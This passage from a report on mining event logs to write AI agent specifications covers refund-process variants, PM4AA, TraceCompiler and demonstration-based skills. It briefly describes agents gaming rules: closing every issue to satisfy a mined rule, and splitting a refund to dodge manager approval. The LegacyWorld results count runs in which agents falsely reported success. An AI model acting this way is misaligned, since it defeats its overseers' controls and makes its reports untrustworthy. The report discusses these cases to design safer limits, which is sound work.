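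| R, P, N (3 cases) | The clerk read the order, but the system records only changes | The clerk paid without looking at the order | The order system's access log |
| R, C, A, P, P, N (1 case) | The bank rejected the first transfer, so the clerk sent it again | The customer received the money twice | The bank statement |

For the late approvals, if a message shows that the manager agreed at 10:50 and the payment went out at 11:00, an approval event at 15:00 has the wrong time for the decision, and the analyst could stop at the first step and record a false alarm. But this depends on what the policy means by approval. If it requires a click in the approval program, the manager's earlier agreement was a workaround that broke the rule. In the second step, the analyst would find out whether the company has since changed the policy, for example to allow approval by the end of the day. In the third,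 the analyst might learn that the approval program was down that morning.

Any late approvals left after these steps go into the fourth step as a group. The customers got their money sooner and the managers eventually approved every refund, but the payments broke the rule. Sooner or later a manager will refuse a refund that has already gone out. Payment software can easily prevent this by holding a refund until someone approves it, so the result is "negative".

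The six cases share the same sequence of activities but may belong in different categories. Four could be phone approvals and two real violations. Grohs and colleagues acknowledge that identical deviations can have different causes and so differ in desirability, but they left root causes out to keep the framework manageable. A company that labels the whole variant "harmless" after looking at one case may therefore be wrong about the other five.

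The access log is better for ruling out the innocent explanation of the missing checks than for confirming it. If nobody opened the order before the payment, the clerk can't have read it there, but opening the order doesn't prove that anyone read it. Alternatively, the three refunds could belong to a product recall for which the company had already checked all the orders together. They would then be exceptions because of their case type, and the agent could handle such refunds the same way if the order number is on the recall list.

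The bank statement should be enough to resolve the double payment, unless the two transfers were instalments of the approved amount. In that case, the analyst needs to compare their total with the approval. There is only one such case, so there is nothing to group in the fourth step, but one duplicate payment can cost more than all six late approvals.

### The long tail of variants

An analyst can investigate ten refunds by hand, but real logs often have thousands of variants. *Differentially Private Event Logs for Process Mining*, by Elkoumy, Pankova and Dumas, gives these counts. The BPI Challenge is an annual competition in which researchers and analysts study a real organisation's log.

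| Public log | Process | Cases | Variants | Cases per variant |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BPI Challenge 2012 | Loan applications | 13,087 | 4,366 | 3.0 |
| BPI Challenge 2017 | Loan applications | 31,509 | 3,942 | 8.0 |
| BPI Challenge 2019 | Purchase orders | 251,734 | 11,973 | 21.0 |
| Sepsis Cases | Hospital treatment | 1,050 | 846 | 1.2 |
| Road Traffic Fines | Fines in an Italian municipality | 150,370 | 231 | 651.0 |

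The traffic fines look the most like the refund log. *Navigating Process Mining* (2024) counts 56,482 cases in their largest variant, which is more than a third of the total. The sepsis log is at the other extreme. To cover 80% of the cases, the sepsis log needs 635 of its 846 variants and the 2012 loan log needs 1,748 of its 4,366, according to *An empirical investigation of different classifiers, encoding and ensemble schemes* (Tama, Comuzzi and Ko, 2020). Both shares are far above the fifth that van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook gives as typical.

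The number of variants also depends on which events the analyst keeps. The 2017 loan log has 3,942 variants when it includes 24 activities. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) uses a version with the same 31,509 applications but only ten activities, which has 102 variants. A company can therefore shorten its review considerably by leaving out steps that no rule could apply to, but if it leaves out too much, it will also miss violations.

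A process can have many variants without having many deviations. In the emergency department that Fasolino studied, the 1,754 stays followed 884 variants, and the most common one covered only 4.3% of them. A model computed from the log reproduced every stay, though its precision was only 0.71. Fasolino concludes that the department has no prescribed process from which staff could deviate. That may be true, but the model's perfect fit is weak evidence for it, because the basic inductive miner always produces a model that reproduces every case in the log. It would do so even for a department whose staff broke strict protocols daily.

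### What filters, clusters and comparisons discard

The usual way to deal with a long tail of rare variants is to remove it. *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) removed infrequent traces from the 2012 loan log before computing a model, which left 612 variants and 9,333 cases. Both totals fell by 3,754, so each removed variant had only one case. Together, these cases made up 29% of all applications. An agent that could follow only the remaining variants would have no path for these applications, although the bank's staff had handled them.

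The filter that removed all ten deviating refunds would also have removed a legitimate exception that was just as rare. For example, if two customers had died and the clerks had paid the refunds to their heirs after checking the documents, the filter would have removed those two cases.

Clustering keeps one representative for each group of similar traces. *Conformance Checking Approximation using Subset Selection and Edit Distance* (2019) measures similarity by edit distance, the number of activities inserted or deleted to turn one trace into another. To save computing time, the method aligns only some traces and estimates the fitness of the rest. Choosing the most frequent variants usually gave the tightest bounds on fitness, but clustering gave better bounds for the sepsis log, which has no very frequent variant.

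A method that works for estimating an average score can be bad for finding rules. If software divides the refund log into three clusters with the smallest total distance, their representatives are R, C, P, N; R, C, A, P, N; and R, C, D, N. The payments without a check join the first cluster because they are one deletion away from its representative. The double payment joins the second for a similar reason. The late approvals are one edit from R, C, P, N but two from R, C, A, P, N, so they are grouped with the small refunds that need no approval. An analyst who reads only the three representatives will not see the missing checks, the double payment or the late approvals.

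Other methods compare groups of cases. *Business Process Variant Analysis based on Mutual Fingerprints of Event Logs* (2019) compares how the Italian municipality handled fines of at least 50 euros with how it handled smaller ones. The paper uses "process variant" for such a group, which can contain many different sequences. Splitting the refund log at 100 euros shows that all the late approvals fall on one side, but the analyst has to know which attribute to split on.

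Deviance mining starts from cases already labelled as normal or deviant and searches for patterns that separate the two. *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021) tested this on nine real logs. Some of the labels came from the logs themselves. In one test, the label depended on whether a sepsis patient's trace contained an admission followed by two particular blood tests. Such a test can show whether a method recovers a known pattern, but not whether it can detect harm.

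Comparing cases by outcome also misses risks that haven't caused harm yet. In all six late approvals, the manager approved the refund and the customer was entitled to it, so these cases count as successes if the label is "customer received the correct refund". The danger would show only if a manager refused after the payment, and the log has no such case.

### Variants that nobody has seen

The next refund may follow a sequence that isn't in the log. The Good–Turing estimate gives a simple figure for this:

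*chance that the next case has a new variant ≈ variants with exactly one case ÷ all cases*

The double payment is the only variant that occurs exactly once in the refund log, so the estimate is 1/100. This makes sense because removing any other case leaves at least one case of the same variant among the remaining 99. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single case, and the true chance could easily be several times higher.

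In the 2012 loan log, 3,754 of the 13,087 cases follow a variant that occurs only once, so the estimated chance that the next case follows a new variant is 29%. The sepsis log has 846 variants in 1,050 cases, so at least 642 of them must occur only once, and the estimated chance is at least 61%. An agent permitted to follow only the sequences in that log would need help with most new patients.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams*, apply two of their measures to event data. Completeness is the share of all existing species that the sample contains. Coverage is the probability that the next observation belongs to a species already in the sample. For completeness, one first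 needs the total number of species, which the Chao1 estimator calculates like this:

*estimated total = S + f₁² ÷ (2f₂), or S + f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ 2 if f₂ = 0*

Here S is the number of species in the sample, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. In the paper's example, a window of nine events contains A three times, B and C twice each, and D and E once each. The estimated total is 5 + 4/4 = 6 activities. Completeness is then 5/6, or 0.83, and a separate formula gives a coverage of 0.82.

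In the refund log, the completeness figure alone might lead a manager to conclude that the agent will never meet anything new. The log has six variants, one of which occurs once and none twice, so the estimated total is 6 + 0 = 6 and the log is 100% complete. Its coverage, however, is only 0.99. The two results are compatible because Chao1 estimates a lower bound, so there are at least six variants.

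Kabierski, Richter and Weidlich (2024) argue in *Addressing the Log Representativeness Problem using Species Discovery (Extended Abstract)* that a log can be complete for one purpose and incomplete for another. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python library that lets the analyst choose whether to count activities, pairs of consecutive activities or whole variants as species. All six activities in the refund log occur at least ten times, so the log is probably a good guide to which tools the agent needs. It is less reliable for the order in which the agent may need them.

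These estimates are hard to verify because the true process is usually unknown, a problem *Estimating Global Completeness of Event Logs* also describes. They assume that every species would turn up again with enough data, but a recording error may never recur. Imenkamp and colleagues warn that such errors can keep a log from ever reaching full completeness. Coverage is more robust because a few stray errors matter less as the log grows.

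A small log can also make the estimated chance of seeing a new variant too low. If the double payment turned out to be a recording error and the analyst deleted it, no variant would occur only once, and the estimate would drop from 1% to zero. But 99 refunds are too few to rule out new variants.

### When the process changes

A log also mixes different periods. Imenkamp and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change, known in process mining as concept drift. They could look like this at the refund company:

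| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Sudden | The company moves all approvals to a new program overnight |
| Recurring | Temporary staff handle the wave of returns after every Christmas |
| Gradual | One team tries a shorter check, and the other teams adopt it over the year |
| Incremental | The company keeps making small changes to its forms until the work looks quite different |

Dates can change the explanation of a deviation. If all six late approvals happened before the company introduced the approval rule, they aren't violations, and the model is unsuitable for that part of the log. If they all happened in the last two weeks, the clerks may have started working around the new program.

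Frequency filters are also more dangerous when a process changes. Suppose that last month the company began to require a second signature for refunds above 1,000 euros, and four cases have followed the new rule. A filter that removes variants with fewer than five cases deletes the only sequence now allowed for these refunds, but keeps the old one because it had years to accumulate cases. An analyst should therefore check when each variant first and last occurred, as well as how often.

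Using only recent cases avoids outdated behaviour but leaves fewer examples of rare events. Imenkamp and colleagues' software adjusts the period automatically. It collects events until the estimated coverage reaches a threshold, which it also adapts as it runs. On real logs, this produced more accurate models than fixed-size windows and coped better with change.

If an agent's limits came from a model that updates automatically, though, they would also pick up the clerks' new mistakes, so it's safer to have someone review the specification when a change is detected. New variants appear constantly in the loan and sepsis data, so a single one would be a poor reason for review. A sudden rise in their number would be more informative.

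### Choosing what the agent may do

Once the company knows what it can about a variant, it has to decide how the specification should treat it.

| Treatment | Evidence the company needs | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Confirmation from someone responsible that the behaviour is acceptable in every case | Checking the order a second time |
| Permit under a condition | The reason it is acceptable, in the form of a fact that software can test | Paying without approval up to 100 euros |
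| Require approval | A rule or a risk that calls for human judgment, and a named role with the authority to decide | Paying more than 100 euros |
| Forbid | A rule against it or a serious possible harm, and some assurance that no legitimate case depends on it | Paying a large refund before approval |
| Hand to a person | A sign that the existing rules don't settle the case, and someone available to take it | Paying the heirs of a customer who has died |

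Frequency alone is not enough for any of these treatments, but it can help the company decide which variants to investigate first and how many people it needs for approvals and unusual cases.

The company doesn't always have to find out what its clerks did before writing the agent's specification. Even if the three clerks had read the orders, the company can forbid the agent to pay without a recorded check, because the agent can easily check an order and record the result. The clerks' manager can decide separately whether they were careless.

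Late approvals are similar, except that waiting for the manager delays the refund. If managers take two days to click the button, the company may prefer to accept their agreement by message. The specification would then need a condition that software can test, such as a reply from the manager's own account that includes the refund number and amount.

The double payment needs more investigation. If the company forbids all second payments, a customer whose first transfer bounced will never get the money, but if it allows them without conditions, the agent may pay twice. A suitable rule would allow a second payment only after the bank has confirmed that the first transfer failed. The current log doesn't record this confirmation, so the company would have to connect the agent to the bank's records or give these cases to a person.

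Handing every unfamiliar sequence to a person is manageable for refunds if only about one in a hundred is new. With the 2012 loan log, a person would have to take about 29 cases in a hundred at first, and with the sepsis log more than 60. Organisations with this much variation need rules that let the agent take harmless new paths, and should reserve human attention for cases in which a rule fails or doesn't apply. When a person takes over, it helps to record the reason for the decision as well as the decision. If several employees approve a payment to a customer's heirs after seeing the same two documents, the company can consider making those documents a condition for such payments.

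## Generating agent specifications from mined models

Once the refund company has sorted its variants, it has a process model, some rules and a list of decisions, but it still has to turn them into an agent. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* automates that work for software projects. Its pipeline, PM4AA, takes the history of a GitHub repository and produces written specifications and running agents.

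### From a repository to eight roles

The researchers tried PM4AA on Commitizen, an open-source project that began in 2017. The pipeline has six steps:

1. A program downloads the project's history and stores it as an object-centric event log. For Commitizen, this gave 21,488 events from eight years, involving 1,459 issues (bug reports and requests), 2,765 commits (saved code changes) and 589 user accounts.
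2. Another program reads the commit messages. Many projects start each message with a label such as "feat" for a new feature or "docs" for documentation. In Commitizen, 62.2% of the commits followed this convention, and the program turned each of them into a task of a known type.
3. A classifier gives every user exactly one role.
4. The pipeline builds a separate log for each role from the events in which its users took part.
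5. Mining software computes three models from each role's log: an object-centric directly-follows graph, a diagram in the standard notation BPMN, and a set of Declare rules. A language model also writes a description of the role.
6. A coding assistant, IBM's BOB, turns all of this into an application with several agents.

These are the roles, in the order in which the classifier tests for them, except that the four specialist roles have no order among themselves:

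| Role | Who gets it | Users | Events |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bot | Automated accounts | 6 | 3,394 |
| Issue reporter | People who discuss issues but have never committed code | 425 | 16,037 |
| Maintainer | People with at least 20 commits of at least three task types | 8 | 2,149 |
| Quality engineer | People who mostly do quality work | 37 | 194 |
| Technical writer | People who mostly write documentation | 23 | 71 |
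| Feature developer | People who mostly add features | 20 | 100 |
| DevOps engineer | People who mostly work on builds and releases | 4 | 15 |
| Contributor | Everyone else | 66 | 236 |

The researchers chose the role names and the 20-commit limit themselves, so the log determines only which role each person gets. Giving each person a single role also removes useful evidence. The eight maintainers wrote documentation and tests as well as code, but all their events went into the maintainer log, which left the technical writer log with 71 events over eight years.

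### What became of the mined rules

The directly-follows graph leaves out activities and connections that account for less than about 2% of the events in a role's log. For issue reporters, the cut-off is about 320 events, so something they did 300 times would not appear in the graph. For technical writers, the cut-off is one or two events.

For the Declare rules, PM4AA treats each issue as a case and requires a minimum support of 0.5. This threshold is low for a rule that an agent must follow. In the refund log, the rule "every case contains a payment" would pass, and an agent following it could not refuse a refund.

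Only two of the eight roles, the bot and the issue reporter, produced informative rules. Users in the other six performed just one type of activity in the log, so there was no order of activities to find. The paper's example of a mined rule is Existence1[closed], which requires the activity "closed" to happen at least once. The rule doesn't restrict who may close an issue or when, so an agent could satisfy it by closing every issue on arrival.

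The finished specification for the issue reporter contains a much better limit, which is that the agent should not close issues without strong evidence that they are resolved. This can't have come from Existence1[closed], which pushes the agent towards closing issues. The paper doesn't link the limit to any event or mined rule, and a language model probably supplied it. The prompt for the role descriptions covers responsibilities, activities, common sequences and a business interpretation, but not what the role must not do or when somebody else has to agree.

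The last step changed the roles again. The application has five agents, one of which combines the feature developer, contributor, maintainer and DevOps engineer because their work looked similar. Combining them may be practical, but maintainers of open-source projects can usually merge code, unlike occasional contributors. No role in the log matches the combined agent, so the log can't be used to determine what that agent should be allowed to do.

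PM4AA gives its models to a coding assistant as background material, so nothing forces the resulting agents to follow them. In *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows*, Fillies, Fillies and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter arrangement in SemTalk, a commercial modelling tool that most of them work on. There, software executes a BPMN diagram directly. The diagram determines which step comes next, fixed conditions select the branch, and a human approval can be a separate step. An agent reasons freely only inside the steps assigned to it. In such a system, the 100-euro limit would be a branch in the diagram that the agent couldn't override.

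### Three smoke tests and ten readers

The researchers ran three smoke tests, basic checks that software works at all. A request for a longer readme file went to the technical writing agent. A request for a function that prints "hello world" went to the implementation agent, which planned the change and a pull request for review. A report of crashes with large CSV files went to the bot agent, which planned to label it and assign a maintainer as reviewer. The researchers count all three as correct, although the implementation agent's responsibilities include bug fixes. None of the tests gave an agent a reason to exceed its limits, so they don't show that the limits hold.

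Ten students, teaching assistants and PhD researchers then read the specifications for the feature developer, quality engineer, technical writer and issue reporter, and rated them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) without using the agents.

| Quality of the specification | Median |
|---|---:|
| It is clear what input the agent needs | 4 |
| It is clear which tasks the agent can take on | 4 |
| Working with the agent would take little effort | 4 |
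| A reader could find the cause of a mistake | 3 |
| It is clear when the agent may act alone and when it must wait for a person | 2 |

The score for effort is hard to interpret, because the researchers say they worded this statement negatively but print a positive version.

The good scores for inputs and tasks are weak evidence that process mining helps. Readers gave the quality engineer a median of 5 for clear inputs and the feature developer 4.5, but both roles had only one type of activity in the log, so the mined order of events can't explain these scores. A language model could probably write a clear job description for a quality engineer without seeing any log, and the study had no comparison that would rule this out. The researchers considered using standard software roles as a baseline but thought they would overlap too much with the generated ones. A more informative test would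 have the same model write specifications from the role names alone, then ask Commitizen's maintainers which set fits their project better.

PM4AA therefore shows that software can get from a repository's history to running agents. Whether the mined rules improve those agents remains open.

The low score for acting alone is easier to explain, because an event log can record that a maintainer merged a change, but not whether anyone else was allowed to or whether the maintainer had to ask first. The technical writer agent scored lowest, with a median of 1.5. Readers seemed unsure whether it would publish its text or only draft it.

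Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want teams to write these decisions down before building an agent. They sort actions into three tiers: those the agent may take without review, those it may propose but not take without a person's approval, and those it may never take. They also ask for explicit stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts, because an agent without them may keep trying. Whether an agent asks about a gap also depends on its harness. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, the same model asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another.

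### Running a mined model directly

PM4AA's tests also don't show how well an agent performs if it follows a mined model closely. *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on queries about finance, sports, travel and weather with validated sequences of tool calls. The researchers computed a model from these sequences with PM4Py, a process mining library that PM4AA also uses, then made that model the workflow for new queries.

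The tool correctness score was based on the longest series of calls that appeared in the same order, with identical arguments, in both the new run and the reference run. Dividing the length of this series by the length of the longer run penalised both missing and unnecessary calls. A language model scored the final answers.

| Method | Tool correctness | Answer score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mined model, run directly | 0.10 | 0.16 |
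| Ordinary agent without a workflow | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The mined model did badly because knowing the usual order of calls doesn't help with understanding a query or filling in the arguments. FlowScout uses the mined model only as a starting point. It adds steps for a language model, runs the workflow on past queries, compares the results with the reference answers and revises the workflow over up to 30 rounds. In the finance domain, the starting workflow had an answer score of 0.21 before any revisions. Revising without a mined starting point gave 0.56, and combining the two gave 0.73. The runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and needed at most six tool calls.

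So a mined model can be a useful first draft if there is a reliable way to test and correct it. But FlowScout's feedback rewards a workflow for matching its reference runs. If the refund company used its raw log as the reference, the six late approvals would count as correct.

### Order and data dependence

In the refund log, notification comes directly after payment in 84 cases, but it may not need anything from the payment. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system built around this difference between order and dependence. The system mines the traces of AI agents rather than people, and these traces contain a lot of accidental order. An agent may make two unrelated calls one after the other, look up documentation in between, or repeat a call that failed.

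TraceCompiler requires call *a* to come before call *b* only if two conditions hold:

- An argument of *b* contains a value that *a* produced.
- The value could not have come from anywhere else, such as the user's request, fixed background information, a default setting or another earlier call.

For each accepted dependency, the system records the value, the call it came from and the other possible origins that were ruled out. If the value could still plausibly have come from elsewhere, the system marks the dependency as "suspected" and leaves the two calls unordered. *AgentTrails* (2026) similarly turns chronological traces into graphs that connect calls with the results they use, but does so to help people inspect and compare runs.

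Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, finds the payment reference K58 and sends the refund to K58. If the reference appears nowhere else, the lookup has to come first. But a manager's approval usually produces no value that the refund step uses, so TraceCompiler's dependency rule would allow the approval to come after the refund. The system can label the approval as required by policy and keep it in the workflow, but the rule would still not require it to come first.

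Data dependence identifies the steps that would fail in a different order. A payment can go through without approval, so the company needs a rule against it. The company could create a data dependence by having its approval program issue a number that the payment tool requires.

To measure how well the rule finds dependencies, El Yadouni and Li used 3,375 computer-generated travel dialogues whose reference plans contain 15,775 dependencies. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that are real, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

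| A call depends on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The latest call that could have produced a value it uses | 0.928 | 0.943 | 0.936 |
| The call directly before it | 0.584 | 0.908 | 0.711 |
| The call directly before it, if the pair is frequent | 0.617 | 0.842 | 0.712 |
| Every earlier call | 0.231 | 0.998 | 0.376 |

More than 40% of the directly consecutive calls had no dependency between them, and keeping only frequent pairs barely helped. This is a serious problem for deriving agent rules from directly-follows graphs. But the comparison gives the value rule an advantage, because the other methods received only the order of the calls and not their arguments.

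The test also provides little evidence about the second condition. It used a simplified program that, after its exclusions, had 8.2 possible producers left on average and picked the latest. When El Yadouni and Li had it pick at random instead, precision fell to 0.403, so most of the accuracy comes from recency. The full system, in which a language model weighs the alternatives, scored 0.992 on both measures, but only in a single run on 250 dependencies.

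### Compiling a workflow and refusing to

El Yadouni and Li tried the full system on two tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In one, an agent requests money through the payment app Venmo. Three recorded runs contained 34 calls, about half of which looked up documentation. The compiled workflow needs 11 calls for the same three requests, assuming the user is already logged in.

TraceCompiler compares the arguments of repeated calls so that it can remove retries safely. Several searches for different songs are real work, while repeated attempts at the same search are retries. This makes sense for building a workflow, but an auditor would need the original log. If the refund company's double payment consisted of two identical calls, the system could discard one as a retry and lose the evidence that the customer had been paid twice.

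Next, the researchers built the workflow from each pair of the three Venmo runs and tested it on the remaining one. Each held-out run had seven tests of the final state, and the workflow passed 15 of the 21. It passed all seven on two of the runs. In the other run, the person was not among the user's Venmo friends and appeared only in the phone's contacts. Neither source run had used the contacts, so the workflow passed only one test, but it escalated without sending a request, which is a good way for a payment task to fail.

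El Yadouni and Li originally claimed that the runs showed both ways of finding a person were necessary, but they later found that the phone contacts alone would have worked in all three cases. A trace contains only the path that the agent took, and an untried path might have worked just as well. Similarly, if clerks always check an order in the accounting program, this doesn't mean that the company should forbid the agent to check it elsewhere.

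For the other task, which applies the songs on a to-do list to a Spotify playlist, TraceCompiler refused to produce a workflow because the traces didn't show whether the agent had added or removed the songs. An earlier processing step had merged "show playlist", "add song" and "remove song" under one activity name, which removed that distinction. The system's instructions also forbid leaving such a choice to a language model at run time, since that model would have even less evidence.

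The Venmo workflow is less cautious because it lets a language model choose between the two address books and doesn't require a person to confirm who receives the request. A company might well want a stricter rule for real money. The test result also depends partly on the researchers, who translated the workflow into code by hand and wrote the rules for parsing the user's request. They don't report how many of AppWorld's 56 recurring tasks the system would compile and how many it would refuse.

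García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, automated every step from traces to workflows for three other AppWorld tasks: following artists, changing alarms and deleting songs. The compiled workflows solved all 30 held-out cases, while the original agent solved 29, and their median cost was 1/98 of the agent's. The held-out cases had new users and data, but their instructions also appeared in the traces, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of request.

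When compiled from one trace, the alarm workflow solved four of ten cases and the song workflow solved two, because the compiler treated details of that run as fixed parts of the procedure. When compiled from three traces, both workflows solved all ten cases. In the refund example, a single trace of a 140-euro refund would not show whether the amount is fixed or changes with each request.

Collecting more traces doesn't settle every requirement. In earlier attempts, García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same traces three times, and each result made a different assumption about which values the user would supply and which the workflow should look up. In another attempt, the workflow made all the right changes but never reported that the task was complete. The researchers had to write down both requirements separately from the traces.

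### The refund specification, clause by clause

The refund company can now write its specification. In the table, "mined" marks a clause that was inferred from the log and that a manager confirmed. "Policy" marks a clause that comes from the company's written rules or the law. "Person" marks a decision by the refund manager that isn't in the log, the rules or the law.

| No. | Clause | Source | Basis |
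|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each customer who is entitled to a refund receives the correct amount, once. | Person | The end state in the log is only "customer notified" |
| 2 | The agent may look up orders, request approval, pay, decline and notify customers. | Mined | Clerks do all of these in the log |
| 3 | It may not change orders, prices or bank details, or approve refunds itself. | Person | The absence of an action from the log doesn't show that it is forbidden |
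| 4 | It checks the order before it pays or declines the refund. | Mined | 87 of 90 paid cases and all ten refusals |
| 5 | It records the result of the check under the refund number. | Person | Three paid cases have no recorded check |
| 6 | The order belongs to the customer, and refunds on it never exceed its price. | Person | The log has no owners or prices |
| 7 | A manager approves any refund above 100 euros before payment. | Policy | Company rule, which 21 of 27 large refunds followed |
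| 8 | The approval includes the refund number and amount. A higher amount needs a new approval. | Person | The log records only that an approval happened |
| 9 | All refunds on one order count together towards the 100-euro limit. | Person | The company rule doesn't mention split refunds |
| 10 | The agent pays each refund once. | Mined | 89 of 90 paid cases |
| 11 | It may pay again only if the bank confirms that the first transfer failed. | Person | The log doesn't explain the double payment |
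| 12 | If a customer withdraws from an online purchase, the agent pays without undue delay, at most 14 days after the company learns of it. | Policy | Consumer law |
| 13 | It uses the original means of payment, unless the customer has expressly agreed to another and pays no fee. | Policy | Consumer law |
| 14 | It declines only for a reason on the company's list. | Person | The log has ten refusals and no reasons |
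| 15 | It notifies the customer after a payment or refusal. | Mined | All 100 cases |
| 16 | The run ends with one successful payment or one refusal and a notification, or with a handover to a clerk. | Person | The log contains no handovers |
| 17 | If the manager doesn't reply within two working days, the agent asks the deputy. It does not pay in the meantime. | Person | The log contains no unanswered requests |
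| 18 | It hands the case to a clerk if the order is missing, the customer has died or disputes a refusal, or a tool fails three times. | Person | The log contains no such cases |

Clauses 12 and 13 follow the EU rules in *Consumer Information and Right of Withdrawal for Distance and Off-Premises Contracts*. Neither could have come from the refund log, which doesn't record when a customer withdrew or how they paid. The deadline also affects clause 17, since an agent that waited indefinitely for a manager could make the company break the law.

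Clause 7 requires approval before payment because money is hard to get back. Auditors generally prefer preventive controls like this one. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), written for federal managers, emphasises preventing problems such as improper payments. A private company doesn't have to follow it, but the same reasoning applies.

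Clause 9 closes a loophole in clause 7. Yang and colleagues warn that agents can technically comply with a rule by exploiting gaps in how a system logs events. Here, the agent could split a 180-euro refund into two 90-euro refunds with separate numbers, and neither would need a manager.

A program needs the clauses in a more exact form. Clause 4, as it applies to payments, and clauses 7 to 9 become:

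*□(Pay(x, m) → ◆Check(x))*

*□((Pay(x, m) ∧ t > 100) → ◆(Approve(x, m′) ∧ m′ ≥ m))*

Here *x* is the refund number, *m* the amount of the payment, *m′* the amount the manager approved, and *t* the total refunded on the order, including this payment. The shared *x* ties each check and approval to its own refund.

Clause 14 can't become a formula of this kind, because somebody has to judge whether a customer's situation matches a reason on the list, but it can still be partly checkable. The workflows of García-Carrasco and colleagues require a language model to answer certain questions by choosing from a declared set of options, and reject any other answer. The refund agent could choose a reason in the same way, and choosing "none of these" would send the case to a clerk. The program would detect an invented reason, but not a wrong choice from the list.

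Only four of the 18 clauses come from the log. Three come from policy or law, and the other eleven are decisions somebody had to make. The manager could probably have written the four log clauses from memory. The log was more useful for finding questions the manager might not have thought of. The missing checks led to clause 5, and the double payment led to clause 11.

The source of a clause also determines who may change it. If the company raises the approval limit to 200 euros, clause 7 should change that day, even though years of records will still show approvals at 100. If clerks start skipping the order check, clause 4 should stay as it is until the refund manager finds out why.

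## Writing agent instructions from demonstrations and past runs

The refund specification sets out what the agent must and must not do, but not how to operate the company's software. For example, clause 4 requires the agent to check the order, but the agent still has to find the right screen. Many older business programs offer no tools that an agent can call, so it has to click through the same menus as a clerk. Recording a clerk doing the task once and having a language model write the instructions may be quicker than writing them by hand.

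### From a recording to a skill

Agents often receive such instructions as a skill, a folder with a text file called SKILL.md. At first the agent sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it reads the rest if the task seems to match. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* explains how users of its Mac app can make one with the "Record a skill" feature. The app captures the screen, clicks, typing and speech for up to about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving.

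OpenAI's Codex app has a similar feature for Macs. According to OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the draft skill covers when to use the workflow, which inputs it needs, what steps to follow and how to verify the result. Both companies ask users to supply what the screen doesn't show. OpenAI suggests adding naming conventions, default values and decision points after the recording. Anthropic suggests talking while recording, for example to explain why you skip a step.

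Neither company's instructions include test results, but research on similar systems does. Xiao, An and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-SOP*, describe one that Baidu developed with a client in the power industry. It works in four steps:

1. A recorder saves every click and keystroke with a screenshot from just before it.
2. A language model that can read images turns each action into an instruction. A click at a certain position becomes a click on a named button, and typed text becomes "type the project name into the project-name field".
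3. A person adds professional rules and marks the values that change from task to task.
4. The agent receives the instructions one step at a time and compares the screen after each step with the recorded one.

For a refund, the third step would include marking the order number as an input. Otherwise the agent might look up the order shown in the recording for every customer.

The researchers tested the system on five tasks in PVsyst, a program for designing solar power plants. They counted a task as completed if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. Without the recorded procedure, Qwen3-VL completed one task, Opus 4.7 two and GPT-5.5 three. With it, each model completed all five. When Qwen3-VL received the raw recording without the second step, it completed only two. Users could also add rules after watching an agent fail, so some of the improvement may come from those corrections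 rather than from the recording.

A single demonstration largely supplies what an event log lacks, and vice versa. A recording of a 60-euro refund includes every click but no manager's approval. A recording of a 140-euro refund includes the approval, but a model can't infer from it whether every refund needs one. The event log doesn't include the clicks, but it covers enough cases to reveal an approval threshold near 100 euros.

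With only one case, it is also impossible to separate requirements from habits by counting how often each step occurs. If the clerk glances at the customer's earlier orders, the instructions may include that as a step. However, the company can choose who demonstrates the task and ask them to follow the rules.

### Recordings compared with expert instructions

*LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a recording can replace instructions written by an expert. It used 28 tasks in Windows programs, such as adding a patient in dental software or setting up a payroll. Experts had confirmed that 18 of the tasks resembled real work. Each agent tried every task once with an expert's step-by-step prompt and once with an unedited prompt that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a single screen recording.

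Each run took place on a fresh virtual machine. Afterwards, a validator program compared files, database rows or returned values with what the task required. The researchers counted a run as a valid success if the agent reported completion and the result passed this check. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent reported success but the result was wrong, or if the agent failed and left unwanted changes behind. They counted the remaining runs as safe failures.

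| Agent | Valid success, expert prompt | Valid success, video prompt | Unsafe, expert prompt | Unsafe, video prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 50.0% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.4% | 46.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.9% | 25.0% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 7.1% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
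| GPT-5.4 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each agent ran once per task and prompt, so a single task changes its score by 3.6 percentage points. Gemini's small gain is one task and could easily be chance. The losses of the first four agents are harder to attribute to chance, since each completed five to eight fewer tasks with the video prompts. GPT-5.4 completed only one task with either prompt, which may reflect how it worked with the study's shared harness more than its ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

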